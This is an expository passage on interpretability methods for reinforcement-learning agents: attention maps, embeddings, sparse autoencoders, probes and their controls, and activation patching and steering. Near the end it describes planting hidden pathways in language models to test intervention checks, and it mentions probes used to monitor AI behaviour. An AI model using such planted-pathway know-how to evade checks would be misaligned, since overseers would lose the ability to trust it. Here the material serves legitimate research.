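In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) accept the criticism and try to build the missing tests into the method. They add up the map's values over each object's pixels, average over a fixed set of frames, and express the result as each object's share of the agent's "attention". They repeat the measurement on the same frames throughout training, so a change in the shares must come from the weights and not from an object's size or colour. They then compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat key results with other types of map, and run a behavioural test.

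Their clearest result comes from Breakout, where they tested ten agents per algorithm. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks. For agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly, the figure was about 20%. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The attention profiles therefore distinguished the agents that were vulnerable to a change in the bricks, but did not show what those agents used the bricks for.

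Another experiment added a second, unrewarded ball to Pong. The agents continued to give it some attention, and in a separate test with 100 trials per agent they still sometimes pursued it. These results are useful for diagnosis because the score alone would not have revealed the habit.

The paper's third case is less conclusive. Simulated arms trained to press coloured buttons relied more on their sense of joint position than on vision, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that the arms had learned where the buttons were. New agents trained with moving buttons paid more attention to the buttons but performed far worse. Moving the buttons for the original agents, rather than training new ones, would have tested the suspicion directly.

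The method also requires someone to choose the objects in advance. A profile with entries for "ball" and "paddle" has no entry for the distance between them, even if the agent uses that distance.

### Embeddings of an agent's internal states

Attribution maps highlight regions of the screen. Another method is to collect activations from many moments of play and look for structure in them. In an early example, *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of DQN agents over 120,000 game states. They then used t-SNE, an algorithm that receives no labels, to plot the states as points on a plane, with similar activations close together. Afterwards they coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the number of missing bricks, and looked for clusters they could name.

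In Breakout, Zahavy and colleagues found a group of clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once the agent's activations entered this group, they stayed there until the tunnel was finished, then moved to clusters in which the ball was travelling above or below the wall. The researchers interpreted this as a hierarchy of skills and concluded that the agent had learned an internal model of the game.

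The clusters are weak evidence that the network models the game. Successive frames look alike, so almost any embedding will keep a stretch of play together. The last hidden layer also feeds directly into the value estimates, so it has to separate states with different values even if the network has no model of the game. Zahavy and colleagues compared their preferred clustering with 10,000 random ones, and none scored better on their criteria. However, random clusters ignore time and appearance, so clusters made from raw pixels, or from the activations of an untrained network, would be a more demanding baseline.

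To test what the clusters represent, an experimenter would predict where the activations for new states should fall. For example, the experimenter could open the tunnel artificially and add bricks elsewhere to keep the total constant. If the clusters track the tunnel, the activations should move to the later group and the agent's play should change too. If they track the number of bricks, neither should happen.

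Embeddings are also hard to compare between agents. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a t-SNE plot uses one agent's representation, so it is unclear how to place a second training run on the same plot. It partly solves this by embedding the game's memory contents, which are comparable across agents. The plot then shows which situations the agents reach, but not how they represent them.

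### Principal components and the dynamics of memory

An embedding treats each moment as a separate point, but a recurrent state follows a path through time. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (2023), Singh, van Breugel and colleagues studied such paths in agents that search for the source of an odour carried by shifting wind. At each timestep the agent receives three numbers, two for the wind and one for the odour, and chooses how to turn and how fast to move. Its recurrent state has 64 units. The researchers trained 14 agents and analysed the five that found the source most often.

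The researchers first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in activation space along which activity varies most. The first five to eight directions accounted for 90% of the variance, so they could plot most of the activity in a few dimensions. This alone does not show that training produced a simple solution. An untrained network with the same three inputs might also have low-dimensional activity, and running one would provide a baseline. Directions with little variance can also affect behaviour.

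The next step was to look for fixed points. The recurrent state follows the rule

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the input and W, V and b are learned. A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself while the input stays constant. Activity that starts near a stable fixed point settles there, which makes it a natural way to store a memory, and researchers have explained other recurrent networks as systems that move between such points. Singh and colleagues found none. Strictly, at least one must exist for any constant input, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1. Their result is better understood as evidence that these agents' activity does not organise itself around fixed points.

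In four of the five agents, the activations instead formed a funnel-shaped pattern while the agent followed the plume and a repeating loop after it had lost the scent. The loop could come from repetition in the input rather than from an internal program for searching. A lost agent flies in spirals or zigzags and senses the wind relative to its own heading, so its input repeats as well. Holding the input constant would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the loop should continue if the network generates the rhythm by itself.

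The same equations give an estimate of how long the network retains information. Near a given state, each step multiplies a small disturbance along an eigenvector of the derivative matrix ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ by the corresponding eigenvalue, λ. If |λ| is below 1, the disturbance fades with a timescale of τ = 1/|ln|λ|| steps. With λ = 0.92, τ is 12 steps, or about half a second in this simulation. Most of the timescales Singh and colleagues measured were no longer than this.

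To test this reading, they trained networks without recurrence that received between 2 and 12 steps of past input. Longer histories helped most in the harder tasks, such as those where the wind changed direction, which supports the conclusion that brief memory may be enough in steady wind. The recurrent agents did better still in every task. Their few longer timescales may contribute to this advantage, but the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

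### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often hard to interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a policy represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of several quantities and each quantity is spread over several units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It is trained on the policy's saved activations and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set.

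Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent playing the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The agent sees a board of nine objects and puts them one at a time into four numbered buckets. A hidden rule determines whether each move is accepted. This version has two possible rules, and the agent is never told which one applies.

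| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The correct move for every shape differs between the rules, so one move is enough to identify the rule. The agent, a transformer, often tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move.

For each activation vector h, an encoder computes a list z of feature activations, none of them negative, and a decoder uses z to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

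L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the features from losing information. With this term alone, every feature could be active at once. The second term penalises the sum of the feature activations, so a larger β leaves fewer features active. Both terms can be small if each feature follows one quantity that is present only some of the time. The third term, which Tan and colleagues weighted by α = 0.1, is an addition to the usual objective. It uses G, a linear readout meant to reproduce the agent's action logits ℓ from the features.

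Tan and colleagues then looked for features that matched the agent's choice of shape or bucket. A feature's precision for "bucket 2" is how often the agent chose bucket 2 when the feature was active. They grouped all features with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured recall, the share of bucket-2 decisions in which at least one of these features was active. Average recall was 0.785 for shapes and 1.000 for buckets.

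The perfect recall for buckets is weak evidence on its own, because the agent chose a bucket only 51% of the time on average when at least one feature in that bucket's group was active. Each feature produces few false positives, but they occur at different decisions for different features, so they add up across the group. A group that was active at every decision would also have a recall of 1, with a precision of about 25% if the agent used the buckets equally often. The autoencoder also had at least 8,720 features for vectors of 256 numbers, so some matches could arise by chance. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how many. The third term in the training objective also rewards features that predict the agent's action, which partly explains why features match the chosen bucket.

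Some individual features are more specific. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time, as expected of a first guess. Tan and colleagues describe this feature as matching a strategy of trying one rule before knowing which applies. But they based the description on the 64 decisions with the highest activation, which are also consistent with a feature that encodes only "circle to bucket 1, first move".

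The researchers did not alter any features, so the study does not show that the agent uses them. An intervention could test this, and also whether the features encode the agent's current guess about the rule or only its next action. If they encode the guess, changing it from rule 1 to rule 2 should redirect all four shapes to their new buckets. If they encode only the next action, the intervention should change that one move but not how the agent treats the other shapes.

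## Probes and what they show is encoded

Tan and colleagues trained their autoencoder without specifying any features, then interpreted the ones it learned. With a probe, the experimenter first chooses a property, such as the distance to the nearest predator.

### Fitting a linear probe

The simplest kind is the linear probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its prediction as

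ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector of one layer, and the experimenter fits the weights W and b while keeping the agent's own weights fixed. The function g leaves the result unchanged when the probe predicts a number, such as distance, and turns it into probabilities when the probe predicts a category, such as whether a predator is in view. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so any more complex computation must have happened before the probed layer.

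To probe the foraging agent for predator distance, an experimenter would run it for several hundred episodes and save its 512-number recurrent state at every timestep. The simulator supplies the true distance y as the label. The experimenter sets some episodes aside as a test set and fits the probe to the rest by minimising

Σᵢ (wᵀhᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with 512 free weights can otherwise fit noise. The experimenter chooses λ using part of the training data, never the test set.

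The usual score for a numerical property is R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², computed on the test set. It is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the probe does only as well as always predicting the mean ȳ. If distances have a standard deviation of 10 squares and the probe's root-mean-square error is 5 squares, R² is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75.

### Accuracy when one class dominates

Accuracy is the obvious score for a probe that predicts categories, but it can be high even when the probe has found nothing. Suppose a predator is in view in 50 of 1,000 test timesteps. Probe A always predicts "no predator" and is 95% accurate. Probe B detects 40 of the 50 predators but gives 60 false alarms, so it is 93% accurate.

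| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| F1 for "predator" | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 for "no predator" | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

A class's F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections of that class, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. For Probe B and "predator", this is 80 / (80 + 60 + 10), or 0.53. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. Probe B, the useful probe, has a much higher macro F1 than Probe A despite its lower accuracy. Probe A still scores 0.49, so a macro F1 score also needs to be compared with the score from always guessing the most common class.

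Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 22 games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They took labels, such as the positions of balls and enemies, from the games' memory, and dropped variables that hardly varied. Always guessing the most common value gave an average accuracy of 0.24 but an average F1 of 0.14.

### What each control rules out

Training a probe on the raw observation shows how much of the score of a probe on the activations depends on the network. For the position of the cheese in the gridworld, a probe on the pixels may do as well as one on the activations. This control is more informative for an agent with memory. If a predator has gone out of view and a probe on the recurrent state predicts its position better than a probe on the current observation, the agent has probably kept information from earlier timesteps.

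A probe on an untrained network with the same design shows how much of the score depends on training. Layers with random weights mix the pixels into many new combinations, some of which happen to make a property easy to read. Probes on an untrained convolutional network had an average F1 of 0.44 across the games Anand and colleagues tested, using frames from random play.

Anand and colleagues also probed PPO agents trained on 50 million frames, and these did worse than the untrained control network. On frames from the agents' own play, the average F1 was 0.27 for the trained agents, 0.38 for the untrained network and 0.11 for guessing the most common value. The Pong agent averaged the maximum score of 21, yet its probe's F1 was 0.09. The agent probably had some information about the ball, since it is hard to win every point without any. But the probe had to pick exact values out of 256 possibilities,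 and it read the layer that feeds the policy, where the agent may need only the ball's rough position relative to the paddle. The researchers call these results preliminary, but they are a good reason not to treat a low probe score as evidence that information is absent.

The third control tests whether the probe has learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. The control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

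| Probe | Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity is useful alongside the untrained control, as the last two rows show. The probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than the one on an untrained layer, but its higher selectivity suggests that it relies less on recognising individual words.

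In the gridworld, the equivalent control would give each of the 25 squares a random label and train a probe to predict the label of the mouse's square. Even a linear probe on the pixels could learn all 25 labels, because the pixels show directly where the mouse is. A high control score can therefore come from information in the activations rather than from an overly powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Low selectivity is still a useful warning, because a probe that can memorise a label for each square needs the activations to encode only position.

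### Data that the agent generates

Successive timesteps in an episode are nearly identical. If an experimenter randomly assigns 80% of timesteps to the training set, a timestep in the middle of an episode has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in that set. The probe can then score well by matching test vectors to neighbouring training vectors, without finding a relationship that holds in new episodes.

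*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured this kind of leakage in sensor recordings cut into overlapping windows. With a random split, starting the windows 100 samples apart instead of 2 lowered median precision by 0.256, although wider spacing also leaves fewer windows for training.

Training on the past and testing on the future only partly corrects inflated test scores. In *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026), a network that separates images into colour and shading scored 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 with a split by time within each scene, and 16.16 on scenes it had never seen. The split by time removed only a quarter of the inflation, because characters and lighting persist through a scene. A maze's layout likewise persists through an episode, so experimenters should hold out whole episodes, and whole layouts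 if they recur across episodes. *MotionMEM* (2026), a study of robot policies, divides episodes into five groups and tests a probe on each group after fitting it to the other four. It also weights every episode equally, so that long ones don't dominate the score. When there is only one long recording, a gap between training and test data can help, such as the 20 seconds that *BrainWideBench* (2026) leaves between blocks of brain activity.

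The policy also determines which states the experimenter sees. A mouse that always runs along the bottom row and up the right-hand column visits 9 of the 25 squares. On that route, its distance from the cheese is always 8 minus the number of steps taken. A probe for distance and a probe for elapsed time would therefore fit equally well, and more data from the same route would not separate them. Starting the mouse on other squares would separate them, but it might produce activations that never occur in normal play.

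For the same reason, probe scores are hard to compare when the data come from different policies. Anand and colleagues probed an untrained network on Breakout, so training cannot explain why it scored 0.51 on frames from random play but 0.34 on frames from a skilled agent.

Probe results are also harder to interpret when the labels describe the agent's own future, because that future depends on what the agent will do. A probe could predict the mouse's position four steps ahead just because the mouse always takes the same route, so its present square determines the later one. The probe's accuracy suggests something like a plan only if it beats a prediction from the mouse's present position, heading and time. Probes for a box-pushing agent's future moves or a foraging agent's future position need the same baseline.

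*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses a control that would also suit agents. It shuffles labels among states at the same position in a sequence, which preserves any link between label and position but removes any other link between labels and states. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases in the main analysis. The equivalent for an agent would be to shuffle labels among states from the same timestep of different episodes.

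### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a network, which outputs move probabilities and an expected result, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed only the network, testing for over a hundred human concepts at every block of layers and at many training checkpoints.

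Each concept is a function that computes a number or a yes-or-no answer from the board. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and include king safety, mobility and an overall score for the position. The researchers wrote 116 more, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They took positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, and used 100,000 positions to fit the probe for each numerical concept and 30,000 to test it. Each of the network's 20 blocks outputs 16,384 activations, so they penalised the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights, which sets most of them to zero.

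They used the same human positions for every checkpoint, so changes in score had to come from the network. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the classes, so guessing would be right half the time. They split the data by position rather than by game, which can leak information from the training set into the test set. But if a game has about 80 positions, their sample contained roughly 8 million, and a test position's neighbour had about a 1% chance of being in the training set. The risk is greater for rare concepts, because balancing the classes uses a larger share of the positions where the concept is present.

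The controls were probes trained on the raw board and probes trained to predict random numbers. Probes could easily predict each side's piece count from the raw board, so we can't learn anything about training from high scores for it. Many other concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board. The random numbers are a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's, because each position had its own number and no probe could predict it for a new position. This control can detect faulty evaluation, but not a probe that succeeds by memorising a simpler property.

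From 64,000 of the million training steps onward, a probe on the network's activations after ten blocks predicted Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75. The probe's R² was very low early in training, rose substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Probe scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. The network's preferences among opening moves also changed rapidly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, but so much changed in this period that the timing is not enough to link any one concept to a change in play. A second training run gave similar results.

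Probe scores for checks, threats and possible queen captures rose over the first blocks of the trained network, while the score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move rose throughout. McGrath and colleagues interpret the latter as at least one move of look-ahead inside the network, though recognising familiar mating patterns could produce the same score.

Probe accuracy for other concepts, including threats and the difference in piece counts, peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. The researchers infer that the network probably uses this information in intermediate steps and then discards it or encodes it in a nonlinear form. A network can also discard information it never needed, so the fall alone is not evidence of use. The fall does show that studying only the last hidden layer, as Zahavy and colleagues did with their embeddings, can miss information present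 in earlier layers.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of the overall score was furthest from Stockfish's. In all 12 of these where the predicted score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to account for such captures, because the program's search plays out exchanges separately. The probe's errors therefore seem to reflect a real difference between the two programs' evaluations.

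A probe can find only concepts that researchers have chosen to label. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted concepts new to human chess from AlphaZero's activations, then tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them from example positions.

### Task progress in a robot policy

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe to detect when a robot is failing. The robot's policy, π0.5, receives camera images, joint readings and a written instruction, and outputs short sequences of arm movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 demonstrations of simulated tasks, without any reward, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the probing method would be the same for one.

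They ran 300 successful demonstrations through the policy and labelled each timestep with the fraction of the episode remaining, ζₜ = 1 − t/T, where T is the episode's length. This needs no human labelling, but T is known only once the episode has ended. During a new attempt, the monitor compares the probe's output ζ̂ with the value expected at that time in a successful episode of average length μ:

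s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

If successful episodes average 100 steps, the expected value at step 60 is 0.40. A probe output of 0.70 then gives s = 0.30, which suggests the robot is about 30 steps behind. The monitor raises an alarm when s passes a threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 simulated attempts, half of them failures. A randomly chosen failure had a higher peak score than a randomly chosen success about 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rival monitor that had also trained on failures reached 93%.

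Some of this performance may come from the elapsed-time term, t/μ, which grows at every step whatever the activations contain. An attempt that runs to the time limit can therefore reach a high peak even if ζ̂ never changes. If failures tend to run longer than successes, a monitor based only on elapsed time would also do well. The comparison didn't include one, so it is unclear how much the probe adds. The probe does matter to some extent, because the same formula gave only 61% when applied to the activations of a different model that estimates progress from video.

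Probes on the activations of PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is based, predicted progress in successful attempts with an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.83 for π0.5. Most of the information about progress that probes decoded from π0.5 was therefore available from a network with no training on robot actions.

On a real robot arm, the monitor did well on several tasks but worse than chance on the coffee-bean pouring task, where failures can be hard to see. Each task had only 20 attempts, so the results for single tasks are uncertain.

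Progress only has to be decodable for a monitor to be useful. Barez and colleagues make this point about probes that detect hidden behaviour in language models, where a warning can be useful even if the model never uses the information that triggers it.

### From decodable to represented to used

Explaining an agent's behaviour requires a stronger conclusion. For the chess network, the argument would go as follows:

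1. A linear probe predicts whether White can capture Black's queen, on new positions and better than the controls.
2. Therefore, this information is decodable from the activations.
3. Therefore, the network represents the fact that White can capture the queen.
4. Therefore, the network uses that fact to choose its move.

A good probe score shows that information is decodable if the data split prevents leakage and the score accounts for unbalanced classes. But this is a modest finding, because the board already determines whether White can capture the queen, and processing an input can lose information about it but never add any. As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe measures how accessible the network has made the information. A recurrent state, however, can contain facts about the past that the current observation lacks.

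Inferring that a network represents a property because a probe can decode it assumes that the probe reads that property, and not something that merely accompanies it in the data. This assumption often fails. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be reading the identity of the word. McGrath and colleagues concede that their probes have the same problem. Testing on new positions shows that the correlation holds there too, but not which of the two properties the network computes. New data can help if the two properties vary separately in it, as distance and elapsed time do when the mouse starts from different squares. Even then, if a probe on an untrained network scores as well, there is no reason to think that training created the representation.

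The final inference, that the agent uses the information it represents, requires assuming that later layers read this information and that it affects the action. Fitting a probe cannot test that assumption.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, describe robot policies that encode which object an instruction names but rarely use this information to choose what to pick up. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Linear probes accurately recovered the newly named object from the activations. Yet across four policies in simulation, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the named one in at most 13%. The instruction still had some influence, since replacing it with a random sentence made the robots fail more often.

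McGrath and colleagues suggest testing whether a network uses a concept by intervening on the activations from which a probe reads it. They warn that this may push the network's activity far outside its normal range and make the later computation incoherent.

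## Interventions and what they show is used

Several kinds of intervention can test whether an agent uses the information that a probe recovers. They differ in what they substitute for the original activation h, which may be a single number, a channel or a whole layer.

### Ablation, patching, resampling and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with the one recorded on a second input, x′, which the experimenter usually chooses to differ from the first in one respect, such as the position of the cheese. Resampling draws x′ at random, sometimes only from inputs that share a property with the original. Steering adds αv to the activation, where α sets the strength and v is a vector, often the difference between the activations in two conditions.

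| Procedure | New activation | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Necessity |
| Mean ablation | the average of h over many inputs | Necessity |
| Projection ablation | h − (h·d)d, where d has length 1 | Necessity of the direction d |
| Patching | h(x′), with x′ chosen | Sufficiency or necessity, depending on x′ |
| Resampling | h(x′), with x′ random | Necessity of whatever the two inputs do not share |
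| Steering | h + αv | Sufficiency when adding, necessity when subtracting |

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops when the component's information is removed. It is sufficient if supplying that information produces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs as usual. Patching, which copies activations from one run into another, can test either. Copying a component's activations from a maze with cheese into a run without cheese tests whether they are sufficient to attract the mouse. Replacing the activations in the run with cheese by those from the run without it tests whether the original activations are necessary for that attraction.

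Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. If two channels both carry the position of the cheese, each may be sufficient for the behaviour, in which case neither is necessary. A channel that later layers need in order to work at all is necessary for every behaviour but does not determine any of them.

### The maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues applied several of these procedures to one agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They began with its behaviour, running it in 10,000 mazes. The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at a single decision square. They kept the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the top-right region used in training.

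A logistic regression used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese. The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

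The researchers also concluded that the mouse responds to the straight-line distance to the cheese, as well as to the number of steps. An agent that maximised discounted return would consider only the steps. The evidence for the effect of straight-line distance is weaker. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy only to 81.7%, and its coefficient is zero or positive in 4 of the 13 networks they compared.

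The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. When they moved the cheese, the positive activations in 11 channels moved with it, so the cheese's position can be decoded from this layer. To test whether the agent uses this information, they replaced the activations in all 11 channels with activations from other mazes.

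If these channels affect behaviour only by encoding the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place, and should often change the mouse's choice when it is elsewhere. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the positions matched and in 40% when they differed.

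The gap between these figures is good evidence that the agent uses the encoded position. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects its decisions, perhaps about the walls. The 40% is harder to judge, because the agent may take the same turn for two different cheese positions. A useful comparison would be how often moving the real cheese changes the same decision.

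Mini and colleagues also resampled 11 randomly chosen channels. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly selected channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made almost no difference for the random channels. It mattered for the cheese-tracking channels, but about 70% of the change occurred even when the position matched. The researchers say the effect was weaker than they expected and suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour in general. An average over all squares can also hide large changes at a few forks.

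### Retargeting the mouse with one activation

For a more direct test, the researchers removed the cheese and set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 as they were. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's place in the grid. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it:

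P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here s₀ to sₜ₋₁ are the squares on the path before the target, and a₀ to aₜ₋₁ are the moves between them. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. These scores are probabilities per step, so if every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, although it could still recover from a mistake and arrive later. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

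Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Real cheese changes the image, so it affects every channel and route that responds to cheese. The researchers infer that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, since they chose the channels by eye and could have missed any that encode the cheese less visibly.

The shortfall could also come from the edits. A single raised value only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces in a channel, and the 11 channels may not naturally respond with equal strength. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could record the 11 channels' activations with real cheese on the target square and patch them in. Any remaining shortfall would have to come from activations outside the 11 channels.

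### Steering towards and away from the cheese

Mini and colleagues also built a "cheese vector" by recording the layer's activations with the mouse at the start, then subtracting the activations without cheese from those with cheese. They subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step. At the start square, this reproduces the no-cheese activations exactly, so only its effect on other squares is informative. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, while adding it had no effect.

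A "top-right vector" showed the opposite pattern. The researchers computed it by comparing a maze with an altered copy whose reachable top-right point was higher. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. An experimenter who only added or only subtracted either vector could therefore have misjudged its role.

The cheese vector seems to represent the cheese's location more than a general attraction to cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first, and subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The paper describes the 11 channels as goal representations, but the experiments fit equally well with the channels recording where the cheese is and other parts of the network determining whether the mouse goes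 there.

### Effects that come from disturbance

Any large enough change to a network alters its behaviour, so a change in behaviour alone is weak evidence about what the edited activations represent. The usual control is a random edit of the same size. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), for example, tests methods for steering a gridworld agent towards one of two routes to its goal against a random-activation baseline.

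However, random directions are a weak control. In a space of n dimensions, a random vector's component along any given direction is typically about 1/√n of its length, or about 0.6% for the maze network's 32,768 activations. If later layers respond to only a few directions, nearly all random edits will have little effect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a study of language models, therefore adds a second control. It counts a direction as causally relevant only if its effect significantly exceeds those of 100 random directions of equal length and 10 meaningful directions unrelated to the behaviour.

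Predicting which new behaviour the edit should produce also helps. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) did this with π0.5, the robot policy from the previous section. The researchers recorded activations while the robot did one task and injected them while it faced the scene of another. The robot then carried out the complete movement for the first task. Injecting random vectors of the same length disrupted its behaviour but did not make it perform that task. A general disturbance could make the robot fail, but it is unlikely to make it carry out a specific different task in full.

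### Activations the network would never produce

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often create activations unlike any that occur naturally. Patching can do this even when the activations it combines are both natural. Suppose a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre.

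An edit that adds an unnatural part to an agent's activations is harmless if that part does not affect later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the input is a natural part h plus an unnatural part v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and v has no effect. The edit is misleading if v activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. The agent may then behave as the experimenter predicted, but through a mechanism that has no role in its normal behaviour.

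One reply is to check that edited activations stay close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits changed the length of activation vectors by factors of 0.91 to 1.10, compared with 0.90 to 1.11 between natural activations. It also found that edits at different positions in the text shifted activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position had the predicted effect. This is good evidence that general disturbance did not cause the effect, though a hidden pathway at that position could still have done so.

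Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance checks can detect hidden pathways. They planted extra pathways in language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the network outside its usual range. They counted an intervention as succeeding by the wrong mechanism if it produced the intended answer with the pathways switched on but not with them off.

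In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. When one of these was paired at random with a genuine success, it was farther from natural activations only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the type of pathway, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A check by Liu and Chen worked better. It limited every later unit to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the hidden pathway pushed single units out of range, the check identified most of the interventions that had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

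The practical risk seems to depend on how the experimenter found the intervention. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on single units going out of range. But the researchers also ran an automated search for directions that would produce the desired answer, in models with planted pathways of the more visible kinds. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of the search's successes came mostly through those pathways, since such a search selects any direction that produces the answer, regardless of how it does so. The maze researchers picked their channels by eye and tuned the size of the edit, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

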